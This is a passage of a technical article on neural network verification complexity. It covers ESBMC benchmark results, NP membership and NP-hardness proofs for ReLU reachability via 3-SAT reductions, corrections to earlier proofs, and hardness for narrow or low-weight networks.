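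ReLU networks do not need exponentials or logarithms, so the poor results on whole networks have another cause. The average verifier solved 42% of the programs that contain a single small layer, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. On the 296 programs made from the network competition's reinforcement-learning networks, which have 128 to 512 neurons, only CBMC returned any verdicts, for 80 programs. No verifier returned a verdict on another 35 programs from the same competition. Manino and colleagues say that specialised network verifiers, which reason about real numbers, can check robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

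ESBMC was the most successful of the verifiers that made no mistakes. In a category of 96 ReLU networks that encode logical formulas, it solved all 12 with five inputs, which have between 15 and 40 hidden neurons, 4 of the 12 with eight inputs, and none of the larger ones. Safe networks took considerably longer than unsafe ones, as one would expect, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a network is unsafe. In another category, of networks built so that their outputs change slowly, every network it solved above the smallest size was unsafe.

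Newer versions have not brought steady progress. The researchers, who all work on ESBMC's development, ran each year's competition version on the same 912 programs:

| Version | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The high count for 2023 came from a bug in the implementation of a proof method for loops, which the developers discovered only after the first NeuroCodeBench came out. In 2026, ESBMC timed out on all 798 programs it did not solve.

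The number of branches does not explain all of these failures. One category contains 16 single-input ReLU networks trained to approximate a polynomial. Each has six specifications, which gives 96 programs. Manino and colleagues found the correct answers by running each network on every 32-bit floating-point number from −2 to 3, about two billion inputs. ESBMC solved 6 of the programs and CBMC solved 45. Some of the networks have one hidden layer, with up to 1,024 neurons. With one input, each neuron in that layer switches between inactive and active at most once, so the real-valued function has at most 1,025 straight pieces, which would be easy to check one by one. The likely obstacle is floating-point arithmetic, since a solver has to represent the rounding of every multiplication and addition bit by bit. The researchers plan to adapt the case splits and linear bounds of specialised network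 verifiers to floating-point code.

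## Why is the search for an unsafe input in NP?

The reachability query is in NP if every unsafe network has a certificate that is short and quick to check. The certificate's length must stay below some fixed power of the length of the instance (the network's weights and biases and the specification's inequalities), because otherwise the computer could not read the certificate in the time allowed. An unsafe input can serve as the certificate, but the first published proof did not show that a short unsafe input always exists.

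### The first proof and its gap

Katz and colleagues proved membership in NP in a few lines of an appendix. Their certificate is an input, and checking it takes three steps:

1. Confirm that the input satisfies the inequalities for allowed inputs.
2. Run the network on it.
3. Confirm that the output satisfies the inequalities for unsafe outputs.

Suppose the inputs to Bollig's untidy network are restricted to the unit square, and any output of at least 1.1 is unsafe. The input (1, 0) is then a certificate, because it lies in the square and the network returns about 1.148 on it.

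All three steps take polynomial time in the combined length of the network, the specification and the input. But the input is not part of the instance, and nothing so far limits its length. Most real numbers have no finite description, and a fraction can have arbitrarily many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that Katz and colleagues gave no bound on the length of the input. They doubted only the proof, not the result. An extended version of the Reluplex paper, which came out while Sälzer and Lange's paper was in press, had the same gap.

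The gap affects more than the running time. "Guessing" a certificate in such a proof means assuming that somebody has supplied the right one, or that a computer could find it by trying all candidates in turn. A computer cannot try all real numbers this way, so, as Sälzer and Lange note, the argument does not even show that a search would eventually find an unsafe input when one exists.

The bound needs a proof because the three steps don't use the ReLU. The same argument would apply to a network whose neurons square their sums. Suppose such a network computes y = x² and the only unsafe output is 2. Its unsafe inputs are √2 and −√2, and neither can be written as a fraction, so neither can serve as a certificate in that form. A correct proof has to use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

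### Guessing the activation pattern

Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by guessing an activation pattern as the certificate instead of an input. The pattern has one bit for each ReLU, 1 if it is active and 0 if it is inactive. A network with 300 ReLUs therefore has a 300-bit certificate, which is short enough.

To check the certificate, the computer solves the linear program for that one pattern and accepts the certificate if there is a solution. The program has a variable h for each neuron's output, so that no line has to spell out the earlier layers. With s for the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, a ReLU with bit 1 adds s ≥ 0 and h = s, and a ReLU with bit 0 adds s ≤ 0 and h = 0. A neuron without a ReLU adds only h = s. For the untidy network and the certificate 101, the program is

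```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2  ≥ 0      h1 = 0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2
−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2 ≤ 0      h2 = 0
1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2 ≥ 0      h3 = 1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2
y = 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07
y ≥ 1.1
```

It has a solution at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The other seven certificates fail. For example, 111 allows an output of at most about 1.064. A failed certificate does not show whether the network is safe, and it does not have to. Membership in NP requires that at least one certificate passes if and only if the network is unsafe.

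Both conditions hold for the same reasons that trying every pattern is a correct method. An unsafe input satisfies the linear program for its own pattern, and any solution to one of these programs is a real counterexample. The first reason applies even to an unsafe input with no finite description, because the input is used only in the proof and the certificate contains only the pattern's bits.

The check also takes polynomial time. Each neuron adds at most three constraints, so the linear program is a constant factor longer than the instance. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method, among others, solves linear programs in polynomial time. The simplex method, which Katz and colleagues extended for their verifier, is usually fast, but its standard versions take exponential time on some specially built problems, so the proof cannot rely on it.

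The main step of another proof is Bollig's polynomial-time translation of a ReLU network into a formula of linear real arithmetic. For the reachability query, the formula needs only "there exists" quantifiers. Eduardo Sontag published a proof in 1985 that deciding whether such a formula is true is in NP.

### Activation functions that jump

The linear program for a ReLU network needs no strict inequalities, because the two branches of a ReLU agree at s = 0.

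The journal version of Sälzer and Lange's paper extends the proof to every piecewise-linear activation function, including discontinuous ones. Consider a step function that outputs 0 when s < 0 and 1 when s ≥ 0. If the linear program encoded the lower piece as s ≤ 0 and h = 0, it would allow s = 0 with h = 0, although the neuron outputs 1 there. The check might then accept a certificate for a safe network.

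The lower piece requires s < 0, but a linear program cannot express a strict inequality directly. Sälzer and Lange instead write s ≤ z, where z is a new variable, and minimize z. If z is negative in the solution, s is strictly below 0. For a function with more pieces, the certificate records which piece each neuron is on, and the same method keeps s strictly below that piece's upper end.

They give each neuron its own z and minimise them all, without specifying how to trade one off against another. Using a single z for all the strict inequalities avoids this trade-off. If z has to lie between −1 and 0, its minimum is negative exactly when some solution satisfies all the strict inequalities.

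The same method covers strict inequalities in the specification, such as y > 1. Specifications with "or" are no harder. For the handwritten 7, the certificate only has to include which of the nine other digits scores at least as high as 7.

### Short unsafe inputs exist after all

The repaired proof also supplies the bound missing from the first. Sälzer and Lange derive it from the textbook result that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. The reason is easiest to see when we only need to know whether a solution exists.

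Multiply each inequality by its denominators, so that all the coefficients are whole numbers, and suppose that each has at most b bits. Let n be the number of variables. The solutions form a region with flat sides, and if the region is not empty, it has a corner. (If it extends forever in both directions along some line, it may have none, but setting some of the variables to 0 creates one.) At a corner, n of the inequalities hold with equality, so the corner is the solution of n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule gives each of its coordinates as one determinant divided by another. A determinant of this size is a sum of n! products, each of n coefficients, so its absolute value is below nⁿ · 2^(bn). The numerator and the denominator of each coordinate therefore need at most about

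n · (b + log₂ n)

bits. Both n and b are at most polynomial in the length of the instance, so this bound is too.

One of the collision-avoidance networks has 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, which makes 310 variables. If the coefficients were whole numbers of at most 32 bits, the formula would give about 12,500 bits, or fewer than 4,000 decimal digits, for each numerator and denominator. An actual counterexample is unlikely to need that many digits, but a computer could check one that did.

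An unsafe input is thus a valid certificate if it is short, and the three-step check of Katz and colleagues is correct. More recent proofs use this approach and state the bound on the input's length explicitly. For example, Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with a numerical tolerance is in NP by guessing a rational input and citing a lemma that bounds its length.

Deciding whether a mixed-integer program has a solution is also in NP, but a proof that uses the mixed-integer encoding would still need a limit on the size of the numbers in a solution. The encoding requires a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's sum, and there may be none if the specification does not limit the inputs. When Katz and colleagues tried this encoding with a commercial solver, they used "a very large positive constant" in place of the bounds. A proof would have to establish how large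 that constant must be, which depends on how large the numbers in a solution can be.

### The hard part is the pattern

Each kind of certificate can be converted into the other in polynomial time. Running the network on an unsafe input gives the pattern, and solving the linear program for the pattern gives an unsafe input.

The query is therefore hard because of the choice among patterns, not because the input is real-valued. The unit square contains infinitely many inputs, but a single linear program can handle all those that share a given pattern. The query is easy for networks with few ReLUs because they have few patterns.

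### Certificates for safe networks

To show that a network is safe, one has to rule out every activation pattern. Each pattern can be ruled out with a short certificate. By Farkas' lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers and add them to get a plainly false inequality. The multipliers are the certificate, and anyone can check it by doing the arithmetic.

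Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, built a verifier that records such multipliers. Their example is a network with two ReLUs in a row:

```
s1 = x1 − x2      h1 = ReLU(s1)
s2 = −2·h1        y  = ReLU(s2)
```

The allowed inputs are 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and an output between 0.25 and 0.5 is unsafe. The network is safe, because h1 is never negative and y is therefore always 0. The verifier's proof is a tree with three end points, or leaves:

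- If the first ReLU is inactive, s1 must be at most 0. But s1 = x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, write the equations as x1 − x2 − s1 = 0, −2·h1 − s2 = 0 and s1 − h1 = 0, and multiply them by −2, 1 and −2. They add up to −2·x1 + 2·x2 − s2 = 0. Since x1 is at least 2, x2 at most 1 and s2 at least 0, the left side is at most −2, so it cannot be 0.

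There are four patterns but only three leaves, because the first leaf excludes two patterns. In larger networks, most of the reduction comes from leaves that each exclude many patterns. Isac and colleagues ran 180 queries on the collision-avoidance networks, and their verifier reported that 113 were safe. The proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per query. That average is far smaller than the 2^300 patterns of one such network, but a counterexample for the same network consists of only five numbers.

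Verifiers have bugs and rounding errors, so a "safe" verdict can be wrong, and it comes with no counterexample to run. Users can check a recorded proof instead. When Isac and colleagues checked their proofs with a separate program, 97 of the 113 passed, and 77 leaves in the other 16 failed. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed that all 77 leaves were impossible, so the verdicts were right even though parts of the proofs were wrong. Recording the proofs made the verifier only 5.7% slower on average.

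Nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for every safe network. The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a complete proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

Another kind of proof might avoid this growth, but whether every safe network has a short certificate is an open problem. The safety question is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP reduces to it. If every safe network had a short certificate of any kind, NP and coNP would therefore be equal, which most researchers believe is false. Proving that some family of safe networks has no short certificates would show that the two classes differ, and therefore that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

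Many safe networks do have short certificates. If interval arithmetic proves a network safe, the certificate is two bounds per neuron. Interval arithmetic fails on the max network, but a certificate with two leaves is enough on the unit square.

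## Why is that search NP-hard?

NP includes every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as linear programming, so being in NP does not make a problem hard. To prove that the reachability query is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues reduced 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, to it. Their reduction turns a logical formula into a network that is supposed to have an unsafe input exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Sälzer and Lange repaired a part of the reduction that did not work, then changed the construction so that the network has only one hidden layer.

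### 3-SAT

The variables of a 3-SAT formula are each true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation. A *clause* is three literals joined by "or", and a formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use an example with four variables and three clauses:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

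A clause is false only when all three of its literals are false. The first clause is false when X0, X1 and X2 are all false, the second when X0 and X2 are true and X1 is false, and the third when X1 is true and X2 and X3 are false. Each clause excludes two of the 16 assignments, and no two clauses exclude the same assignment, so ten assignments satisfy the formula. One of them sets X1 and X2 to true and X0 and X3 to false.

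Some formulas have no satisfying assignment. With three variables, there are eight clauses that use each variable once, from (X0 or X1 or X2) to (not X0 or not X1 or not X2). Each of the eight possible assignments makes exactly one of these clauses false, so a formula that contains all eight is unsatisfiable. A correct reduction has to turn this formula into a safe network.

Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT. If 3-SAT reduces to the reachability query, so does every problem in NP. A reduction in the other direction, from the query to 3-SAT, would show only that the query is no harder than 3-SAT.

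### Gadgets for "not", "or" and "and"

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues assemble their network from small pieces that they call gadgets:

```
not(x)         = 1 − x
or(a, b, c)    = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
and(y1, …, ym) = y1 + … + ym
```

The first gadget swaps 0 and 1. In the second, if a, b and c are all 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is 0 or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. A plain sum a + b + c would not work, because a clause with two or three true literals would score 2 or 3 and could offset a false clause elsewhere. The third gadget adds the scores of the m clauses, so it outputs m exactly when every clause scores 1.

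For the example formula, the network computes

y = or(x0, x1, x2) + or(1 − x0, x1, 1 − x2) + or(1 − x1, x2, x3)

When every input is 0 or 1, y is the number of true clauses (Bollig). For example, y is 3 on (0, 1, 1, 0) and 2 on (0, 1, 0, 0), where the third clause is false. If y = 3 is the unsafe output, an unsafe input of 0s and 1s is a satisfying assignment. The reduction would be finished if the inputs could only be 0 or 1.

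### Inputs between 0 and 1

A network's inputs are real numbers, and a specification cannot limit them to the values 0 and 1. Any linear inequality that holds at x = 0 and at x = 1 also holds everywhere in between, so the tightest constraint that allows both is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

That constraint allows x = 0.5, which breaks the reduction. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, negated or not. The literals in each clause then add up to 1.5, so each "or" gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(−0.5) = 1. The network would therefore reach its target output for every formula, satisfiable or not. For the eight-clause formula, the network outputs 7 on every true/false assignment and 8 on (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

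Katz and colleagues saw the difficulty and added another gadget for each input:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

Here ε is a very small positive number. An output of the network counts as unsafe only if each of these gadgets outputs a number between 0 and ε. (The target for y also becomes a range, from m(1 − ε) to m.) Katz and colleagues claimed that an input between 0 and 1 passes this test only if it is within ε of 0 or 1.

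Sälzer and Lange showed that the claim is false. Take ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2. The sums inside the two ReLUs are −0.1 and −0.7, so the gadget outputs 0, which is in the permitted range, although 0.2 is not close to 0 or 1. The gadget's largest output for any x between 0 and 1 is 0.1, at the two ends, so it excludes no inputs. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) therefore passes, and the network for the eight-clause formula still has an unsafe input.

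The corrected gadget is

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and the specification requires its output to be exactly 0. Below 1/2 only the first ReLU is active, and the gadget outputs −x. From 1/2 upwards it outputs x − 1. The output is therefore 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.2 it is −0.2. Apart from the final −1/2, this is the earlier gadget with ε = 1/2. The old test permitted any output up to the gadget's maximum, whereas the new one permits only the maximum itself.

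With n variables and m clauses, the repaired network has n + 1 outputs, one from each bool gadget plus y. The outputs are unsafe if every bool gadget gives 0 and y = m. The specification no longer has to limit the inputs, since bool(x) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Some neurons in this network pass a value on unchanged, but a pair of ReLUs can replace each of them, as in the max network.

Katz and colleagues also repaired the error in the extended version of their paper, in what Sälzer and Lange note is a slightly different way. Another proof, by Ruan and colleagues, used the sign of a number as its truth value and failed for a similar reason. If every negative number means "false", then −3 and −1 both mean "false", but adding 2 to each gives −1, which still means "false", and 1, which does not.

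### A network with one hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange then merged the gadgets into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For the example formula it computes

```
y =   ReLU(1/2 − x0) + ReLU(x0 − 1/2)
    + ReLU(1/2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − 1/2)
    + ReLU(1/2 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − 1/2)
    + ReLU(1/2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − 1/2)
    − ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2)
    − ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)
    − ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)
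```

Each variable contributes two ReLUs and each clause one, so the network has 2n + m = 11 ReLUs. The input to a clause's ReLU is 1 minus the sum of the clause's three literals. For the second clause, that is 1 − (1 − x0) − x1 − (1 − x2), which simplifies to x0 − x1 + x2 − 1. Every input x_i must be between 0 and 1, and the unsafe output is y = n/2 = 2.

The two ReLUs for a variable add up to its distance from 1/2. This distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the variable is 0 or 1. Let D be the sum of these distances over all variables, and let V be the sum of the clause ReLUs, which act as penalties. Then y = D − V.

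| Input | D | Penalties for the three clauses | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first input is a satisfying assignment and reaches the target. The second is an assignment that makes the third clause false, which gives a penalty of 1. The third input still has no clause penalty, but its distance score is now 0.

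The network has an unsafe input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula, and use it as the input. Every x_i is 0 or 1, so D = n/2. Every clause has at least one true literal, so the sum inside its ReLU is at most 0 and V = 0. Therefore y = n/2.
- Suppose an allowed input gives y = n/2. D is never more than n/2 and V is never negative, so D must equal n/2 and V must equal 0. Since D = n/2, every x_i is 0 or 1, and the input is an assignment. Since V = 0, the literals of each clause add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is true. The assignment satisfies the formula.

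Building the network takes one pass through the formula, so the reduction takes polynomial time. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network with 6,000 ReLUs. The reachability query is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The hidden layer in this reduction is wide, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reduction from 3-SAT that works under tight limits on width. Since the query is also in NP, it is NP-complete. Proving that a network constructed this way is safe also proves that its formula is unsatisfiable.

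### Why the fast methods fail on these networks

Interval arithmetic bounds each of the 2n variable ReLUs between 0 and 1/2. Its upper bound on y is therefore at least n/2 for every formula, so it cannot rule out the target.

The relaxed mixed-integer program, in which the switches can take any value from 0 to 1, does no better. For an input x between 0 and 1, the triangle around ReLU(1/2 − x) allows values up to (1 − x)/2, and the triangle around ReLU(x − 1/2) allows values up to x/2, so their sum can reach 1/2 for every x. When every input is 1/2, the relaxed problem therefore allows D = n/2 with no penalties. It allows the target output for every formula, although the network actually outputs 0 there.

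The solver gains information about x only when it starts fixing ReLUs as active or inactive. If it makes ReLU(1/2 − x) active, then x is at most 1/2, and only x = 0 gives the full distance. If it makes ReLU(x − 1/2) active, only x = 1 does. Choosing a ReLU's state therefore amounts to choosing a variable's truth value, so the solver is searching through truth assignments when it searches through activation patterns.

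### How much depends on the exact target

The unsafe set in this reduction is the single value y = n/2. Real specifications rarely single out one value, and a small rounding error could change whether an output equals n/2. If the hardness depended on this exact equality, the result would have little practical relevance.

Replacing "y = n/2" with "y ≥ n/2" doesn't change the question, because y never exceeds n/2 on the allowed inputs. If the formula is unsatisfiable and the three literals of each clause involve different variables, y falls short of n/2 by at least 1 on every allowed input.

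To see why, take any allowed input and round each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This gives an assignment, which must make some clause false because the formula is unsatisfiable. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the amounts by which rounding moved the three variables of that clause. Rounding took all three literals to 0, so their values before rounding were d1, d2 and d3, and the clause's penalty was at least 1 − d1 − d2 − d3. The three variables' distances from 1/2 were 1/2 − d1, 1/2 − d2 and 1/2 − d3, so D was at most n/2 − d1 − d2 − d3. Subtracting the penalty from D leaves at most n/2 − 1.

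For the eight-clause formula, the target is 1.5, but the network outputs 0.5 on every assignment and at most 0.5 on any other allowed input. The reduction would therefore still be correct if every output above n/2 − 1/2 counted as unsafe. An unsafe input might then contain values other than 0 and 1, but rounding them would give a satisfying assignment. In the four-variable example, this lower threshold is 1.5. The input (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) gives y = 1.6 and rounds to the satisfying assignment (0, 1, 1, 0).

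Other reductions confirm that comparing a network's output with a threshold is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose largest output is a whole number n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 if it is not. Froese and colleagues start from a problem about dividing a weighted graph into two parts, and prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether the output of a network with one hidden layer ever exceeds a given threshold.

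A gap of 1 becomes smaller relative to the target as the formula grows. With 1,000 variables the target is 500, so the gap is 0.2% of it. Proving hardness for a tolerance that grows with the network requires a stronger reduction. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives one whose gap is proportional to the number of clauses.

### What follows from NP-hardness

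Suppose a complete verifier always finished in polynomial time. Anyone could then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by building the network for a formula and running the verifier on it. The formula is satisfiable if the verifier returns "unsafe" and unsatisfiable if it returns "safe". Every other problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, so P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP. There is therefore no polynomial-time complete verifier for ReLU networks unless P = NP. Asking whether the network is safe, rather than whether an unsafe input exists, does not avoid this, because the answer to either question gives the answer to the other.

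A verifier that is sound but not complete can be fast, as interval arithmetic is. But if P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time verifier whose "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are all correct must report "unknown" on infinitely many instances. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could store their answers in a table, and the verifier would be complete and still run in polynomial time.

NP-hardness leaves open whether verification takes exponential time. Even if P ≠ NP, the best method for a network with N ReLUs might take about N^(log N) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than 2^N. Ruling that out requires a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Froese and colleagues apply it to the related problem of whether a layer of ReLUs ever gives the same output for two different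 inputs, and conclude that the known running time of 2^N is essentially the best possible. The one-layer reduction gives a similar result for the reachability query, because the hypothesis also implies that 3-SAT takes time exponential in n + m, and the network has only 2n + m ReLUs. If the hypothesis is true, every complete verifier takes exponential time in the worst case, and better methods can only make the exponent smaller.

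NP-hardness does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It describes how worst-case difficulty grows over an infinite family of networks and specifications. A single network with a single specification has one fixed answer, which a verifier may find immediately. The networks in the proof were also not trained, but built with weights that encode a formula. The reduction turns every formula into a network, but it does not show that trained networks contain difficult formulas. Many formulas are also easy to solve. More than half of all assignments satisfy the four-variable example, so a few random guesses would probably solve it.

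Sälzer and Lange write that practical applications easily meet the requirements for NP-hardness. That is true of the requirements on a network's structure and on the values its weights may take, which are very weak. So no verifier can rely on a network's architecture alone to make the problem easy. But only experiments can show whether the weights that training produces make it easy. Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case, but in their experiments their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more.

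## Do smaller or simpler networks escape the hardness?

The reachability query stays NP-hard under almost every limit researchers have placed on the number of connections, the choice of weights, the width and the number of inputs. The 3-SAT reduction had already shown that one hidden layer is enough to make the query NP-hard. The query becomes easy for networks that have few ReLUs, one neuron per layer, or both few layers and few inputs.

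### Few connections and few different weights

In the one-layer reduction, each clause needs a ReLU with three inputs. Sälzer and Lange replace it with three nested ReLUs:

or(a, b, c) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a − b) − c))

When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the result is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. No ReLU here has more than two inputs. The specification can require every clause's output to be 1, so no neuron has to add up the outputs. The query is therefore NP-hard even if every neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weight.

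Verification remains NP-hard with only one input per ReLU if the network may also contain neurons without a ReLU. The only ReLUs needed are then ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2) for each input x, which the specification uses to force x to be 0 or 1. For each clause, an output neuron without a ReLU adds up the three literals, and the specification requires the sum to be at least 1.

Sälzer and Lange also restrict the weights and biases to three values, −c, 0 and d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers. With c = d = 1, the function

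1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

equals 1 − |x|, which is 0 only at x = −1 and x = 1. These two inputs can stand for false and true. For other values of c and d, the function d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx) is 0 only at −d/c² and 1/c. Other constants come from chains of neurons with weight −c, since every two steps multiply a number by c².

The published clause gadget contains a sign error: a true literal raises the sum inside the ReLU instead of lowering it. Multiplying each literal by −c once more, with one extra neuron, repairs the proof. The construction uses some neurons without a ReLU, but when c = d, pairs of ReLUs can replace them without introducing new weight values. The query is therefore NP-hard even for ReLU networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Engineers sometimes round weights to a few values to save memory, but this alone does not make verification easy in the worst case.

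### Simple sets of allowed inputs

In their 2024 paper on injectivity, Froese and colleagues proved that verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, whatever the fixed set of allowed inputs, as long as that set contains a ball, however small. This includes the set of all inputs.

Scaling explains why the size of the set makes no difference. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive at x, it is also positive at x/1000. The output is therefore positive somewhere in a tiny box around 0 exactly when it is positive for some input at all. Biases in the first layer can shift the same function to a box elsewhere.

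### Narrow networks

The *width* of a network is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. In the reductions so far, the width grows with the size of the formula.

At width 1, the query takes polynomial time. The first neuron reduces the inputs to a single number, and all later layers depend only on that number. Each layer's output is monotonic in it, so the next ReLU's input changes sign at most once. Each layer therefore adds at most one breakpoint, and L layers give at most L + 1 linear pieces, each of which needs one linear program.

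Networks of width 3 can already encode 3-SAT if their inputs can be restricted to certain numbers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* encodes a truth assignment in one input between 0 and 1. In base 4, the input has one digit for each variable, 1 for true and 3 for false. If X1 is true and X2 is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

The network recovers the first digit with a piecewise-linear function:

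```
lead(x) = 1         if x ≤ 1/2
          8x − 3    if 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 3/4
          3         if x ≥ 3/4
```

The slope in the middle causes no errors, because no valid code lies strictly between 1/2 and 3/4. Ordinary binary digits would leave no such gap. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network cannot compute that jump.

Subtracting lead(x) from 4x removes the first digit and moves the others up one place. The network then puts the removed digit at the end. In the example, 7/16 becomes 4 · 7/16 − 1 + 1/16 = 13/16, and the next step turns 13/16 back into 7/16. After one step per variable, every digit has been in first place once, and the input has returned to its original value.

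A second number, p, tracks the clauses and starts at 0. At the start of each clause, p becomes 3/4 + p/4, and the clause's first true literal subtracts 3/4. At the end, p is 0 exactly when every clause contained a true literal. Take the formula (X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2), with two literals per clause for brevity. The input 7/16 makes X1 true and X2 false. The first clause raises p to 3/4, and X1 brings it back to 0. The second clause raises p to 3/4, but neither of its literals is true, so the output is 3/4. The input 5/16 makes both variables true, so the output is 0.

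Each step needs two neurons for the calculation and one to carry the other number along, so width 3 is enough. The depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

However, a specification made of linear inequalities cannot restrict x to the valid codes. The network cannot round other inputs to a valid code either. Bournez and colleagues point out that a continuous function from a convex region into the set of codes must be constant, since it would otherwise have to jump across a gap. The network has to detect invalid inputs instead, and there are two known ways to do this at width 4:

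- *Fractal Gadgets* applies a width-2 network n times, once per variable. The result is 0 only for inputs extremely close to one of the 2^n codes. A fourth neuron carries this result through the clause calculations, and the specification rules out inputs for which it is too large.
- Bournez and colleagues simulate a Turing machine. One number holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, another holds the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third is for intermediate results. The fourth rises above 0 as soon as an invalid digit comes up, and it never falls again. The unsafe set includes only outputs where it is still 0.

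The Turing machine construction covers every problem in NP directly, because a machine can check a certificate in polynomial time and a network can simulate the check with polynomially many layers. The reachability query is therefore NP-complete for feedforward networks of width 4, even when the allowed inputs and unsafe outputs are both boxes. According to *Fractal Gadgets*, the question was still open in October 2026 for widths 2 and 3 when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

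### A single input

The network in *Fractal Gadgets* has only one input, so a small number of inputs does not make the query easy if the depth can grow. With one hidden layer, a single-input network with n ReLUs has at most n + 1 linear pieces. Depth can produce far more. On inputs from 0 to 1, the function

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Ten applications use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs in one hidden layer produce at most 21.

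Verification can also be hard for models that look much simpler than ordinary networks. In a neural additive model, the output is a weighted sum of separate networks, each with one input. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that when the inputs are real numbers, it is coNP-hard to decide whether fixing some of them guarantees the model's prediction whatever the others are. This is a safety question, and it takes polynomial time if each input comes from a short fixed list of values, because a verifier can run each small network on every value in its list.

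### Parameters and regions

All these hardness proofs let at least one measure of size grow without limit. *Parameterized complexity* studies whether the exponential growth in running time can be confined to one such measure, called the parameter. A problem with parameter k is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves every instance of length N in f(k) · N^c steps, where f is any function and c is a constant. For example, 2^k · N has this form, but N^k does not. Both are polynomial in N for any fixed k, but with N = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k · N is about a million, while N^k is 10^30.

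The reachability query is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs, since a verifier can solve one linear program for each activation pattern. But networks usually have many ReLUs. The number of inputs, d, would be a more useful parameter, because networks that control a physical system often have few inputs.

Counting regions instead of patterns helps when the input dimension d is small. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Fifty lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so most of the roughly 10^15 patterns of 50 ReLUs do not occur for any input. In general, n flat boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most roughly n^d regions.

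Within one of these regions, the sums in the second layer are affine functions of the input, so its ReLUs also switch along flat boundaries. They divide the region into at most about n^d smaller ones, and so on through the layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and checks each one with linear programs. They use ℓ for the number of layers including the output layer, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers. If each has at most n ReLUs, the algorithm takes about

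n^((ℓ − 1)d)

steps, times a polynomial in the length of the instance.

The collision-avoidance networks have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so ℓ = 7 and the exponent is 6 · 5 = 30. The table compares the two ways of counting cases for these networks and two other shapes.

| Network | Activation patterns | Bound on regions |
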